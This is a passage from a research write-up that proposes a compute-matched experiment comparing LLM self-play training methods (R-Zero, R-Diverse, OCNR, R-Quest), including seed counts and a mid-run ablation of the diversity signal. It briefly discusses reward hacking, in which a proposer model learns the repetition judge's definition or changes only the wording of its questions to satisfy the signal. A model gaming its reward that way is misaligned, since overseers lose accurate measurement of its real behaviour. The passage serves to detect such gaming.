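A better experiment would run R-Zero, R-Diverse, OCNR and R-Quest from the same starting model, with the same grader and the same computing budget. Matching the number of rounds wouldn't be enough, because some methods use more computation per round than others. To calculate the reward for one question, R-Zero needs ten answers from the solver, while R-Quest can need nine validity checks, ten answers and eight comparisons with other questions. The budget should include all of these, along with R-Diverse's translations into code and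 the extra questions that OCNR writes.

A run of thirty rounds would be ten times as long as R-Zero takes to peak, which is long enough to detect a collapse delayed by a factor of up to about ten. R-Diverse takes around 6 hours per round on eight H20 graphics processors, so one run would take 7.5 days. That is a lot of computing for a university group, but not much compared with what AI companies use for training.

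Each method needs several runs with different random seeds. Dineen and colleagues ran the larger model's unmasked loop three times, and its AMC average still had a standard error of 7.7 points. If the overall maths average varied between runs with a standard deviation of two points, reliably separating two methods that are one point apart would take about 63 runs of each. Three runs would be enough to make a 10-point collapse obvious, but more would help show how much the time of collapse varies, since one run could easily outlast another by chance.

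Researchers should publish every round's scores and choose in advance which rounds to compare. They should also keep the validity audit, the in-domain probe and the repeated-task count out of the rewards, and use a judge that defines repetition differently from the one in training. Otherwise, a proposer could learn the definition along with the task.

To tell prevention from delay, researchers should copy each run halfway through and switch off the diversity signal in one copy. Jia and colleagues did something similar when they removed their entropy bonuses, but only for a solver on a fixed set of problems. In self-play, the comparison could have four outcomes.

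| Signal left on | Signal switched off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | The signal prevents the decline but has to stay on |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The loop no longer needs the signal, or never did |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls sooner | The signal delays the decline |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls at the same time | The signal had already stopped working |

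An ordinary R-Zero run would separate the two explanations in the second row. If that run collapsed, the loop must have needed the signal at some point. Even the first row is convincing only for the length of the run.

The copies would also help detect hacking. If the proposer's wording became plainer after the switch but the mix of exercises stayed the same, the signal had been changing only how the questions were worded.
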